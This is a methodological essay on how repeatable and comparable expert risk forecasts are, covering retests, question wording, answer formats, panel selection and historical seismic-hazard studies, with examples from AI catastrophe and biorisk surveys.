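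The second round was not meant as a retest. Between rounds, the forecasters saw one another's forecasts and learned that the models had given novices no significant help, which most had not expected. Either could be a good reason to change an answer. The direction of the changes suggests that the new information mattered. If the 35 people who changed their forecasts had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split as uneven as 26 to 9 would occur less than 1% of the time.

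The trial result probably doesn't account for every change. Nine people raised their estimates after apparently reassuring news. Some may have started with very low estimates and moved towards the group, and others may have answered a little differently for no particular reason. The result should have least surprised the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial best, yet seven of them changed their outbreak estimates (six down, one up), almost the same share as in the whole group. Fifteen people are too few to prove much, and even an expected result can make someone more confident, but surprise at the trial cannot have been the only reason people changed their estimates.

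The 30 unchanged answers are ambiguous too. A forecaster may have reconsidered the question and reached the same view, or remembered that she said 0.1% and typed it again. Rounding also hides small changes, since someone whose estimate falls from 0.11% to 0.09% will probably write 0.1% both times.

Dropouts also make the two rounds harder to compare. According to a footnote in the Institute's report, the first-round median was 0.3% among the 65 who returned but 0.2% among all 77, although the main text gives 0.3% for the full group as well. If the footnote is right, comparing the first round's 77 with the second round's 65 would have shown no change. A reader with the individual answers could quickly check which figure is correct.

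The other repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is much larger and is run by the same institute. It began in June 2025 and surveys computer scientists, economists, and people in AI companies and policy organisations, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts took part in the first three waves, and that the monthly surveys will run for at least three years and repeat earlier questions from the second year.

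The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated the first question slightly early, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The question, originally asked in the summer of 2025, was how important AI will be by 2040. Participants assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale on which credit cards are a 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

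The averages shifted only slightly, but some individual forecasts changed more. Of the 264, 15% raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. The other 74% stayed within a point of their first forecast, but even a change that small can matter, since one point on the scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity.

AI can change a lot in nine months, so these figures can't separate occasion noise from learning. The evidence changed even while the eighth wave was open, so two experts who answered it two weeks apart could have had quite different information. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a human expert about 1.5 hours, on a benchmark by the evaluation group METR. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over three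 hours for a new Anthropic model.

Murphy and colleagues identified one other repeated sample of AI experts, in which researchers matched people's answers to those they had given in a survey years earlier. Because the surveys were years apart, that study is about how opinions change over time. None of these surveys shows how much an expert's AI risk estimate changes when nothing relevant has happened.

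### How to run a clean retest

In the wet-lab follow-up, the organisers could have added one step, asking all 65 forecasters for their outbreak estimate again before revealing the trial result or anyone else's forecasts. The difference between the original and repeated estimates would have measured occasion noise, plus the effect of anything else that had happened in those three months. The difference between the repeated and final estimates would have measured the effect of the new information. A second round of Delphi or IDEA can't replace this step, because by then the experts have seen the group's answers.

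A retest planned from the start can do better. An interval of about a month is a reasonable compromise for AI, where forecasts can change substantially within three months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in that time. Organisers can also assign experts at random to a retest after two weeks or after eight. If the typical change is about the same in both groups, most of it is probably occasion noise. A larger change after eight weeks could come from new evidence or from fading memory.

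The repeated question should keep the same wording, answer format and briefing material, because a change in any of them could also explain a different answer. Even the same wording can cover a different period when the question is repeated. If experts estimate the chance of an epidemic "within the next two years" in March 2027 and again in April, the second estimate covers a period that starts and ends a month later, whereas "in 2028" refers to the same twelve months both times.

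Hiding repeated questions among others makes experts less likely to repeat their earlier answers from memory. In a survey of forty questions, the organisers can repeat three or four near the end, or they can mix old questions into a later survey of mostly new ones. In fairness to participants, the organisers should tell them beforehand that some questions will recur, without saying which. Repeating a question within one sitting leaves almost no time for the evidence to change, but it underestimates the noise because participants' memory of their earlier answers is strongest then.

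Organisers also need a dated log of new evidence, such as model releases, trial results and disease outbreaks. Kokotajlo and colleagues' update shows what an individual entry can look like. It lists a new version of METR's benchmark, results for three newly tested models, and shorter estimates of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, with Kokotajlo's own estimate falling from 5.5 months to 4. A reader can check whether those things happened and judge whether they justify the change.

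On a panel, the analyst should ask each expert to explain any change only after she has given her second answer, so that the request does not prompt her to look for a change. Even then, people are good at finding reasons for an answer they have already given. It is safer if someone who has not seen the answers decides beforehand which logged events are important enough to count as new evidence. The analyst can then report the typical change separately for experts who had and had not heard of such an event.

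The number of experts determines how precisely a retest can measure all this. The table assumes that the measured typical change is 1.7-fold and that changes are normally distributed on the log-odds scale.

| Experts answering twice | 95% confidence interval for the typical change |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4- to 3.9-fold |
| 20 | 1.5- to 2.2-fold |
| 50 | 1.6- to 2.0-fold |
| 100 | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |

Five experts are too few, because the 95% interval for the wide panel's coefficient of 0.92 would run from 0.52 to 0.99. Twenty would be enough to distinguish modest variation in repeated answers from threefold variation, and going beyond fifty adds little. Real answers are more clustered than a normal distribution (nearly half of the 65 forecasters did not change theirs at all), so the true intervals are probably somewhat wider. If a field has only a dozen qualified people, repeating several questions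 helps, but less than adding people would, because an expert who feels more pessimistic in April may raise all her answers together.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could easily ask its members the same questions again, since it already surveys them every month. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered major harms from AI. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the experts' estimate for an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If the institute asked fifty randomly chosen experts those questions again after a month, it would learn how much such estimates drift on their own.

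### Memory and news

Experts often remember their earlier answers, particularly if they gave a round number or defended it in writing, so a retest partly measures memory. Some will also repeat an old answer to avoid looking inconsistent. Both habits make experts' judgement look more stable than it is. A reviewer therefore learns more from a retest if the answers change threefold than if they hardly change.

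Organisers can gauge how much memory affects the results by asking each expert, after her second answer, what she said the first time. If those who remember correctly changed their estimates by a factor of 1.1 and those who don't changed theirs by a factor of 2.5, the second figure is the better guide to how repeatable a fresh judgement would be. That figure is still imperfect, because experts who thought hard about a question are more likely to remember their answer and may also hold steadier views. Memory isn't always a flaw either, since an expert who recalls her reasoning, checks it and finds nothing wrong should give the same number.

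The opposite objection is that events may have changed between the two rounds, so a changed answer doesn't show that the expert's estimates are unreliable. This is a serious problem for AI, and a log won't record everything an expert learns, for example from a colleague or from her own unpublished work. It can help to have the panel also estimate something just as uncertain on which little news is likely, such as the chance that a natural influenza pandemic begins in 2028. If answers to both questions typically change by a factor of 1.7 in a month, news about AI is a poor explanation for the change. If the influenza answers change by a factor of 1.1 and the AI answers by 1.7, most of the difference may well come from AI news, although people may also have less settled views on a newer subject.

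Sometimes a retest will coincide with a major model release or an outbreak, and comparison questions will not be able to correct for the effect on the answers. The organisers should then publish the second set of answers as an update to the estimate and repeat the retest in a quieter month.

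## How the question is worded and the answer expressed

Experts who give the same answers in March and April may be reacting to the same wording twice. A retest cannot detect this, because wording belongs to the protocol term of the variance model and shifts everyone's answers on both occasions. To find out how much an estimate depends on the wording, organisers have to change only the wording.

### Parallel versions of a question

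The simplest test is to write two versions of a question and give each to a randomly chosen half of the panel. Both halves share the panel term, so it cancels, and the difference between their average log-odds estimates the wording effect. With a small panel, the test can detect only large effects. Using the standard deviations from the earlier example, two groups of 20 could differ by a factor of up to 2.5 by chance, and two groups of 100 by up to 1.5 (95% ranges).

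If 20 experts each answer both versions and all react to the wording in the same way, the margin falls to about 1.3-fold. An expert who recognises the second version may make her answers match, but organisers can reduce this problem by putting the versions in separate surveys, in random order.

Some pairs of questions are logically equivalent, so any systematic difference between the answers is a mistake. In other pairs, one event implies the other. Every epidemic that kills at least a million people also kills at least 100,000, so a panel contradicts itself if it gives the higher death toll a higher probability than the lower one.

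At least for language models, consistent answers to one version of a question are some evidence that answers will be consistent across versions. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents act without asking first, put the same 48 questions to models in five equivalent formats. The share of cases in which a model chose to act varied between formats by 4 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 53 for the most sensitive. Models that answered more consistently when asked the same question again also tended to shift less between formats (rank correlation −0.73).

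### Dates, percentages and odds

Surveys of AI researchers have used parallel versions of the same question since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes two ways of asking when AI will reach a milestone: giving a probability, such as 50%, and asking for the year, or giving a year and asking for the probability. A researcher who names 2040 as the year for a 50% probability should also answer 50% when asked about 2040, but respondents did not treat the two forms as equivalent. Earlier forecasting research had found the same problem but had not established which form is more accurate.

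The research project AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the 50% date was 2116. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the wording seems to be the only explanation for the 69-year gap.

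The same survey asked about extinction in several ways. The median estimate was 5% for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. It was 10% when the question specified *human inability to control* advanced AI as the cause, even though that is only one way AI advances could lead to this outcome. Different researchers answered the two questions, and many chose round numbers, so a few people could have moved the median from 5% to 10%. The means were closer together, at 16% and 19%, but the mean was still higher for the narrower question.

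The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect in a public survey connected with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 project in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of global disasters. According to the tournament's report, the median member of the public put the risk of human extinction at 5% when asked for a percentage. In a version that asked for odds, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The two versions also gave different examples of probabilities, so the odds format may not explain the whole difference.

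A respondent who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might type "1" into a percentage box and "1 in 10 million" into an odds box, without having thought much about either number. Organisers can check what she means by asking her whether extinction is more or less likely than an event with a known probability, such as a fair coin landing heads 20 times in a row (about 1 in a million).

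Experts may be less suggestible. In a comment under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the experts may have been anchored by the background material on AI, which listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. The experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. Withholding the list from half of them would have shown whether it affected their answers.

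Wording can also affect the median answer much more than the mean. *public opinion about existential risk* describes several online studies that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017 on the chance of human extinction within 50 years. The medians ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, a factor of 100,000, while the means ranged only from 11% to 18%. Between 11% and 18% of respondents put the chance at 50% or more, and their answers dominate the means.

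### Two surveys that seem to disagree

Two prominent surveys from the summer of 2026 could give a policymaker opposite impressions of the risk of an AI catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The study covered 24 areas of AI risk, and each expert rated only the areas they knew about. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody takes further AI-specific precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, about 70 times lower than that highest figure.

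The surveys used "catastrophe" for very different events. The panel's ninth wave included a question about a smaller event, which helps in comparing the two surveys.

| | Delphi study: catastrophic harm | Panel: catastrophe | Panel: major harm event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Over 1 million | Over 10% of humanity (about 800 million) | At least 50 |
| Or financial damage | Over $100 billion | Doesn't count | $100 billion |
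| Or other harms | Yes, such as a "total surveillance state" | No | No |
| Cause | One risk area at a time | AI | AI |
| Published figure | Mean | Median | Median |
| Result | Up to 21.5% by late 2030 | 0.3% by 2030 | About 16% by 2031 |

The 16% has to be calculated from two figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the ninth wave. The median expert gives the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050, and a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, apparently on the assumption that it happens at some point. Multiplying the two gives about 16%. If the experts meant one in four without that assumption, the chance by 2031 is 25%.

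Either way, the same panel's estimate is more than fifty times higher when the event is 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage than when it is the death of a tenth of humanity. The definitions could therefore explain nearly the whole gap between the surveys, but they may not, because the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths is much harder to reach than 50. Much of the 16% could come from infrastructure failures that kill hundreds of people, which the Delphi study would not count as catastrophic unless they also did enormous damage of another kind.

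An earlier estimate suggests that deaths alone do not account for the Delphi figures. The 2025 biorisk study put the risk of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 1.5% a year, or about 7% over five years. The Delphi experts gave weapons and cyberattacks 21%, even though the death threshold was ten times as high. The Delphi category is broader, and a cyberattack could qualify through financial damage alone.

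That financial threshold is easy to read in two ways because the severity scale doesn't say whether losses add up over the five years. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so five such years would exceed $100 billion. Only some of that crime involves AI, but an expert who adds up AI-assisted fraud worldwide could reach "catastrophic" without imagining a single disaster. A colleague who pictures one huge event would give a much lower probability. During pilot testing, Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion because some risks already caused more damage than that each year.

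Three other differences probably raise the Delphi figures. The first is that the experts assumed no further precautions. When they assumed "pragmatic" precautions instead, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. The panel's 0.3% presumably allows for whatever precautions people will take.

The second is the use of means, which a few high answers can pull far above the median. The two measures differ most when experts disagree sharply, as Saeri and colleagues report theirs did about the probability of catastrophe. Their data are public, so anyone can calculate the medians.

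The third is the response format. Each Delphi expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone who had no idea and split them equally would give catastrophe 20%. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that people tend to spread probability evenly across whatever categories the analyst offers. An expert who uses whole points also can't answer 0.3%. Even with pragmatic precautions, all 24 risk areas got at least 5% for catastrophic harm, including exposure to toxic content and unequal performance across groups of users. Some experts may think those could end in catastrophe, but a habit of putting a few points in every box would produce the same result. The organisers could test this by merging the two lowest levels for half the panel and seeing whether the catastrophic share rises.

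When other forecasters use the panel's strict definition, their answers are close to the panel's. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports on a project in which AI systems put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 below 0.5%. These systems may have seen the human forecasts, so this is weak confirmation. The best test would be to give half of each panel the other survey's question and answer format. Until someone does, it is reasonable to attribute most of the 70-fold gap to the definitions and to treat the rest as unexplained.

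The difference matters because people compare these numbers with limits. Saeri and colleagues call their 10% line a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move risk areas across it. Yet MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same study, describes a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" under most established frameworks for governing risk. Saeri and colleagues make a similar claim in the paper itself, citing American guidelines on dam safety and tolerable risk. Those guidelines are mainly about deaths, so readers cannot directly compare them with an estimate that also counts financial losses and damage to democracy.

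The headline claim in the panel's own summary is that rapid AI progress makes a global AI-related catastrophe roughly five times as likely as slow progress does. This is true of the estimates for 2050 (5% against 1%) and 2100 (10% against 2%), but the estimates for 2030 (1% against 0.08%) differ by a factor of about twelve.

### Which ransom?

Ambiguity can be harder to spot when the question looks precise. A risk model for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, needed an estimate of how much AI would raise the average ransom. For attacks without AI, the experts' worksheet gave the share of victims who pay as 30% and their average payment as $550,000. The experts had to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks. Read literally, this includes victims who pay nothing, so the starting point is 30% of $550,000, or $165,000.

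The nine human experts all appear to have started from $550,000, which was also their median for the weakest AI system. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, later gave the same worksheet to two panels of language models. In each panel, four of the five members started from $165,000 and one from $550,000. The panels' medians were $180,000 and $175,000, less than a third of the human median. Someone comparing only the medians might have concluded that the models predicted much smaller ransoms.

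Lorenz and Fritz then restated the question to clarify that it meant the amount paid when a victim pays. This removed the misunderstanding, and every estimate for the weakest AI system moved to within 6% of $550,000. One panel stayed close to the human medians for stronger systems too. The other disagreed and ended up 1.7 times higher for the strongest system, because its members expected AI to help criminals extract more.

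Either reading can be right, depending on the rest of the model. If another step already multiplies by the share of victims who pay, an answer of $165,000 counts that share twice. If no other step does, $550,000 overstates the average loss more than threefold. Nobody could tell from the human experts' agreement with one another which reading was right for the model.

Discussion between rounds made the problem worse in one panel. The member who had started from $550,000 saw that its estimate of $575,000 was far above the others, described itself as an outlier and dropped to $275,000. In the other panel, the member whose estimate differed from the rest kept its number and explained that the others were probably mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. A Delphi summary that reports only the spread of the numbers encourages outliers to move toward the group, as the first member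 did.

The written reasons would not always have exposed the problem either. In one of the panels they mentioned only modest increases, and the $165,000 appeared only in the models' longer private reasoning. Organisers of human panels have no such record, but they can ask each expert to write down her starting figure and what it measures before she gives an estimate. They can also work through one answer with her to show the total loss it implies.

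### Points, ranges and words

Even when everyone understands the question, the form of the answer affects how a reader can use it. A single percentage is easy to compare with a limit, but it doesn't show whether the expert is giving a considered estimate or a token small number. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) reports that 7 of 163 participants in the persuasion tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Some may have thought it impossible, and others may have rounded down from one in a million. A follow-up question ("Do you mean impossible, or too small to state?") would distinguish these two groups.

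A range tells readers more than a single number if the expert knows what kind of range to give. A 90% range for the size of a ransom has a clear meaning, since nine out of ten such ranges should contain the true amount. A range for the probability of a one-off epidemic can't be checked this way, because the epidemic will either happen or not. An expert who writes "0.1% to 5%" may mean that her estimate could end up anywhere in that range after another year of research, or that her colleagues' estimates span it. The organisers need to specify one meaning in advance. They should also ask for a best guess, because the midpoint of 0.1% to 5% is 2.6% on the percentage scale but about 0.7% on the log-odds scale.

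Words such as "very low" or "moderate" are even less useful, although the EU's Code of Practice accepts them. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

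Experiments have found similar confusion among readers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. David Budescu, Han-Hui Por and colleagues showed IPCC statements containing such terms to people in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numerical range next to each term brought their interpretations closer to the definitions.

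A reader who interprets "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than the writer intended will overestimate the small risk of a catastrophe. Adam Harris and Adam Corner also found in *Communicating Environmental Risks* (2011) that people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a more severe outcome.

Even when their terms are defined, standard vocabularies have too few words for the small probabilities that matter in AI risk. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0 to 1%. A baseline of 0.3% and a risk of one in a million would get the same label, although the first is 3,000 times as large. A regulator with a numerical limit needs the number, though a developer can add words to explain the estimate.

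### Uncertainty without probabilities

Some analysts think a probability is the wrong way to express the answer. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a probability describes randomness well but mixes it up with ignorance, which it does not describe well. He imagines a six-sided die on which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three faces, she might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But she knows of a star on only one of the six faces, so the evidence for a star is 1/6. Since only two faces are certainly blank, up to four could have stars, and a star is "plausible" to the degree 4/6.

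Lohn takes these measures from Dempster-Shafer theory, an established branch of mathematics. An expert divides one unit among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). *Belief* in the catastrophe is *C*, and its *plausibility* is 1 − *N*. Lohn calculates the probability as *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*), which leaves out ignorance, so experts with very different levels of ignorance can arrive at the same probability.

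| *C*, *N*, *I* | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| 0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

The first two experts would both answer "25%" in an ordinary survey, though the first has plenty of evidence and the second almost none. Knowing this would help a regulator, who could expect new research to change the second expert's estimate a great deal. Lohn also shows that two groups whose probabilities differ 250-fold could have the same belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it.

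Suppose a regulator forbids any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The first expert's figures are all above the limit. The second expert's belief is below it and her plausibility far above it, so the regulator has to decide which to use. A rule based on belief would approve a model that nobody had studied, because belief in a catastrophe is zero without evidence. A rule based on plausibility would forbid almost any new model, because plausibility stays high until someone has strong evidence of safety. The third expert's model would fail the plausibility rule despite a probability of only 0.1%.

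An analyst who converts the figures back into a probability still has to choose how to treat the expert's ignorance. Lohn's formula gives the third expert 0.1%, but splitting that expert's ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give about 25%. Combining experts' estimates requires further choices. In another of Lohn's examples, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Their combined belief ranges from 3% to 32%, depending on how the analyst interprets the rest of their certainty and which combination rule she uses. Lohn calls this variety of results an important shortcoming.

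He recommends, however, that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. This version of the proposal passes the test, because a regulator can compare the probability with the limit and use the extra answers to decide whether to wait for more evidence. If two panels both say 0.2%, but only the first has laboratory results on the hardest steps, she might approve the model the first panel assessed and require a trial for the other.

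The extra questions need parallel versions too. Lohn offers "How certain are you that this risk will occur?" and "How strong is the evidence?" as two ways to ask for the same quantity. An expert who trusts her intuition more than the published research could reasonably answer them differently.

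## Who is on the panel, and whether another panel would agree

A panel of twelve virologists and a panel of twelve AI researchers can give quite different answers to the same clear question. Organisers choose the panel before anyone gives an estimate, so a reader who sees only the final estimate of 1.5% can't tell how much it depends on who was invited. To find out, someone has to recruit a second panel and ask it the same question.

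### What a panel stands for

*Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) loosely explains the "center, body, and range" that the NRC wants a panel to capture. The center is the median of the credible models, the range is how far they spread around it, and the body is the shape of the distribution. If most virologists put a risk between 0.1% and 1% and a few put it at 5%, a report that gives only "0.3%" leaves out the body and the range.

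The idea of treating a panel as a sample of its field comes from earthquake engineering. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) argued that policymakers need the composite judgement of all informed scientists, not that of one expert or panel. Nobody can convene hundreds of scientists, so a panel has to represent them. For the most contested questions, Budnitz and colleagues ask each member for her own assessment, then for her estimate of how views are spread across her field. In their trial workshops, experts disagreed about which single model of ground shaking to use, but they divided weight among all the models in very similar ways. Two virologists who give probabilities of 0.1% and 5% might likewise agree that about a third of their colleagues would give one above 1%.

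According to Hanks and colleagues, the goal is for a panel to represent what the informed community would conclude if it carried out the study itself. It is hard to test whether a panel does this. A poll of the whole field can't settle the question, because most respondents will not have studied the evidence. Hanks and colleagues acknowledge that the guidelines offer no measure of success, so a second panel remains the closest available test.

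### Whose views count on AI risk

Estimating the chance that AI helps someone cause an epidemic requires knowledge from people who rarely meet, whereas an earthquake panel draws on a few neighbouring sciences whose members read one another's work. Virologists know which laboratory steps beginners fail at, and AI researchers have a better idea of how soon a model could help with those steps. Security analysts study who might try to cause an epidemic. Developers' employees have seen models and safeguards that outsiders haven't, and professional forecasters are used to turning scattered evidence into probabilities. For this question, "the technical community" could mean any of these groups or a mixture of them.

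The choice of panel can change the estimate by a factor of several, as it did in the 2022 persuasion tournament. "Catastrophe" there meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% | 5.6 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% | 8 |

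Neither group was simply unaware of the other's arguments. Participants debated for months, with rewards for persuading one another, and the gap hardly narrowed.

Recruitment may explain part of the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates. According to the tournament's report, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People also tend to study AI catastrophes because they already think one is fairly likely, so choosing specialists selects for people who are worried. The superforecasters had proved themselves on questions that resolved within a year or so, which may select for people who expect little to change. Neither group is a random sample of any identifiable community.

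The two kinds of participant sometimes agree. They gave similar answers in the 2025 biorisk study, probably because differences in worldview affect forecasts of one well-defined event in 2028 less than forecasts about the rest of the century.

Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing a community of experts for each step of the risk model. Virologists would estimate the laboratory steps, and security analysts would estimate the number of attempts. However, experts may not keep to their own subjects unless the organisers insist. The NRC describes a project on reactor coolant leaks that needed specialists in valves, pipes and risk modelling. The organisers let the six experts skip any question outside their competence, but the experts generally answered everything. The organisers then had them rate their own expertise in each area from 1 to 5, but the project's report still listed answers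 outside the experts' competence as a possible source of bias. The NRC advises finding experts who are comfortable with every area involved, or else narrowing the question.

Few people are comfortable with every area of AI risk. If a regulator also wants a single overall probability, the organisers should put the question to several communities and report each community's answer separately. If they pooled the answers of 30 virologists and 10 AI researchers, the result would depend on the ratio between the two groups, and there is no theory of representation for choosing that ratio.

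### Livermore and EPRI

In the 1980s, nuclear regulators learned how much two competent expert studies can differ. In 1982, the US Geological Survey suggested that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assess how likely large earthquakes were along the eastern seaboard, where they are so rare that there are few records of them. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the seismic hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains, meaning the yearly chance that shaking at each site would exceed a given strength. The NRC also recommended that the industry carry out its own study, and a group of utilities then funded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to do it.

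| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The regulator | Nuclear utilities |
| Sites | 69 | 56 |
| Where and how often earthquakes occur | 11 experts, each working alone | Six teams of experts |
| How strongly the ground shakes | Five experts | A weighted set of models from EPRI's own analysts |

The Livermore and EPRI studies came out in 1989. Budnitz and colleagues report that at most sites their mean hazard estimates differed significantly, while the medians were much closer. The gap between the means varied with the site and the strength of shaking, but a later revision gives a rough idea of its size. Sobel reports in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* that when Livermore questioned its experts again in 1992 and 1993, its mean estimates fell by a factor of 5 to 30 for shaking at a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. That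 brought them closer to EPRI's. Wherever Livermore's revised mean was still higher than EPRI's, the original means must have differed by more than the factor by which Livermore's fell.

One expert's answers caused part of the trouble. The US Department of Energy (DOE) compared the studies for a standard on protecting its own sites. According to the section *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*, Livermore recognised in 1987 that one of its five ground-motion experts could dominate the upper end of the results, especially at rock sites. Outside reviewers questioned the assumptions behind that expert's model. DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* compares results for its Savannah River site with and without this expert.

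Simple arithmetic shows how one expert can have such an effect. Suppose four of five experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 4,800, which is 21 times the first four experts' estimate and about a fifth of the other expert's. Budnitz and colleagues describe this outcome, which occurred in past studies, as an answer that nobody believes, including the outlier. If the fifth expert had instead said 1 in 10 million, the mean would have been about a fifth below the first four experts' estimate. The median is 1 in 100,000 in both cases, which helps explain why the two studies' medians were closer together than their means.

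The form of Livermore's questions exaggerated the uncertainty as well. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes of each size occur with a straight line:

log₁₀(earthquakes per year) = *a* − *b* × magnitude

In the 1980s, Livermore sent out questionnaires that asked for *a* and *b* and the uncertainty in each. An expert might be sure that her region has one magnitude-4 earthquake a year but not know whether *b* is 0.8 or 1.0. Since the line has to pass through the point she is sure of, *a* is 3.2 in the first case and 4.0 in the second. This gives a magnitude-7 earthquake every 250 years in the first case and every 1,000 in the second. If the analysts treat *a* and *b* as unrelated, they will also combine 4.0 with 0.8, which gives one every 40 years, and 3.2 with 1.0, which gives one every 6,300 years. The estimates then span a factor of 160 instead of four, and the high end again pulls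 up the mean.

In the second round, Livermore interviewed the experts in person, showed them the historical record next to their earlier answers, and asked directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. Their uncertainty shrank a great deal, although their preferred values hardly changed. Sobel reports that the new earthquake rates alone cut the mean hazard about fivefold. New estimates of ground motion cut it by up to another factor of ten, depending on the site. Part of this second reduction may reflect new evidence, because the ground-motion experts attended a workshop on recent research before giving their new estimates.

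Livermore consulted the same experts again, and its results still changed by as much as a factor of 30. If a new panel had produced the lower figures, many people would probably have attributed the difference to who was on it.

In 1997, Budnitz and colleagues concluded that differences between such studies were due to "procedural rather than technical differences". They pointed to too little discussion between experts, too little feedback on the implications of their answers, and a fixed decision to weight everyone equally. The second Livermore round supports this conclusion, but the committee chose not to carry out a forensic review of the two studies, and it acknowledged that nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation for the gap between them. Its conclusion is the informed opinion of seven specialists who had seen many such studies.

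Livermore's figures moved towards EPRI's, but EPRI had not necessarily been right all along. Livermore's range of uncertainty may have been too wide and EPRI's too narrow. According to the DOE section on the working group, EPRI may have underestimated the uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance. DOE's *Risk Engineering Inc Summary Issues* adds that Livermore used more ground-motion models, with a wider range of opinion behind them.

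### What to do with an outlier

Budnitz and colleagues give the example of an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest Mercalli intensity, meaning total destruction, could occur throughout the northwestern United States. As one of five panellists, this expert would get a fifth of the weight. The organisers would find it hard to justify giving this expert less, because they had chosen all five as equally qualified.

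Their solution treats the panel as a sample of seismologists. If an expert with an outlying view agrees that only one seismologist in a hundred would share it, that expert should get about a hundredth of the weight. The rule applies only if the expert's view is far from the rest of the panel's and the expert can't support it with data or reasoning.

This solution is hard to apply to AI risk because it is unclear who belongs to the community. If a panellist puts the risk at 10%, one in a hundred virologists might agree with her, compared with one in five AI safety researchers. The other panellists also help judge whether her reasoning is good enough, and if most of them have overlooked the same problem, they may dismiss the one person who has noticed it. The organisers should therefore publish the result with and without her outlying estimate, together with her argument. If the regulator would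 make the same decision either way, nobody needs to settle whether she is representative.

### Two groups of cybersecurity experts

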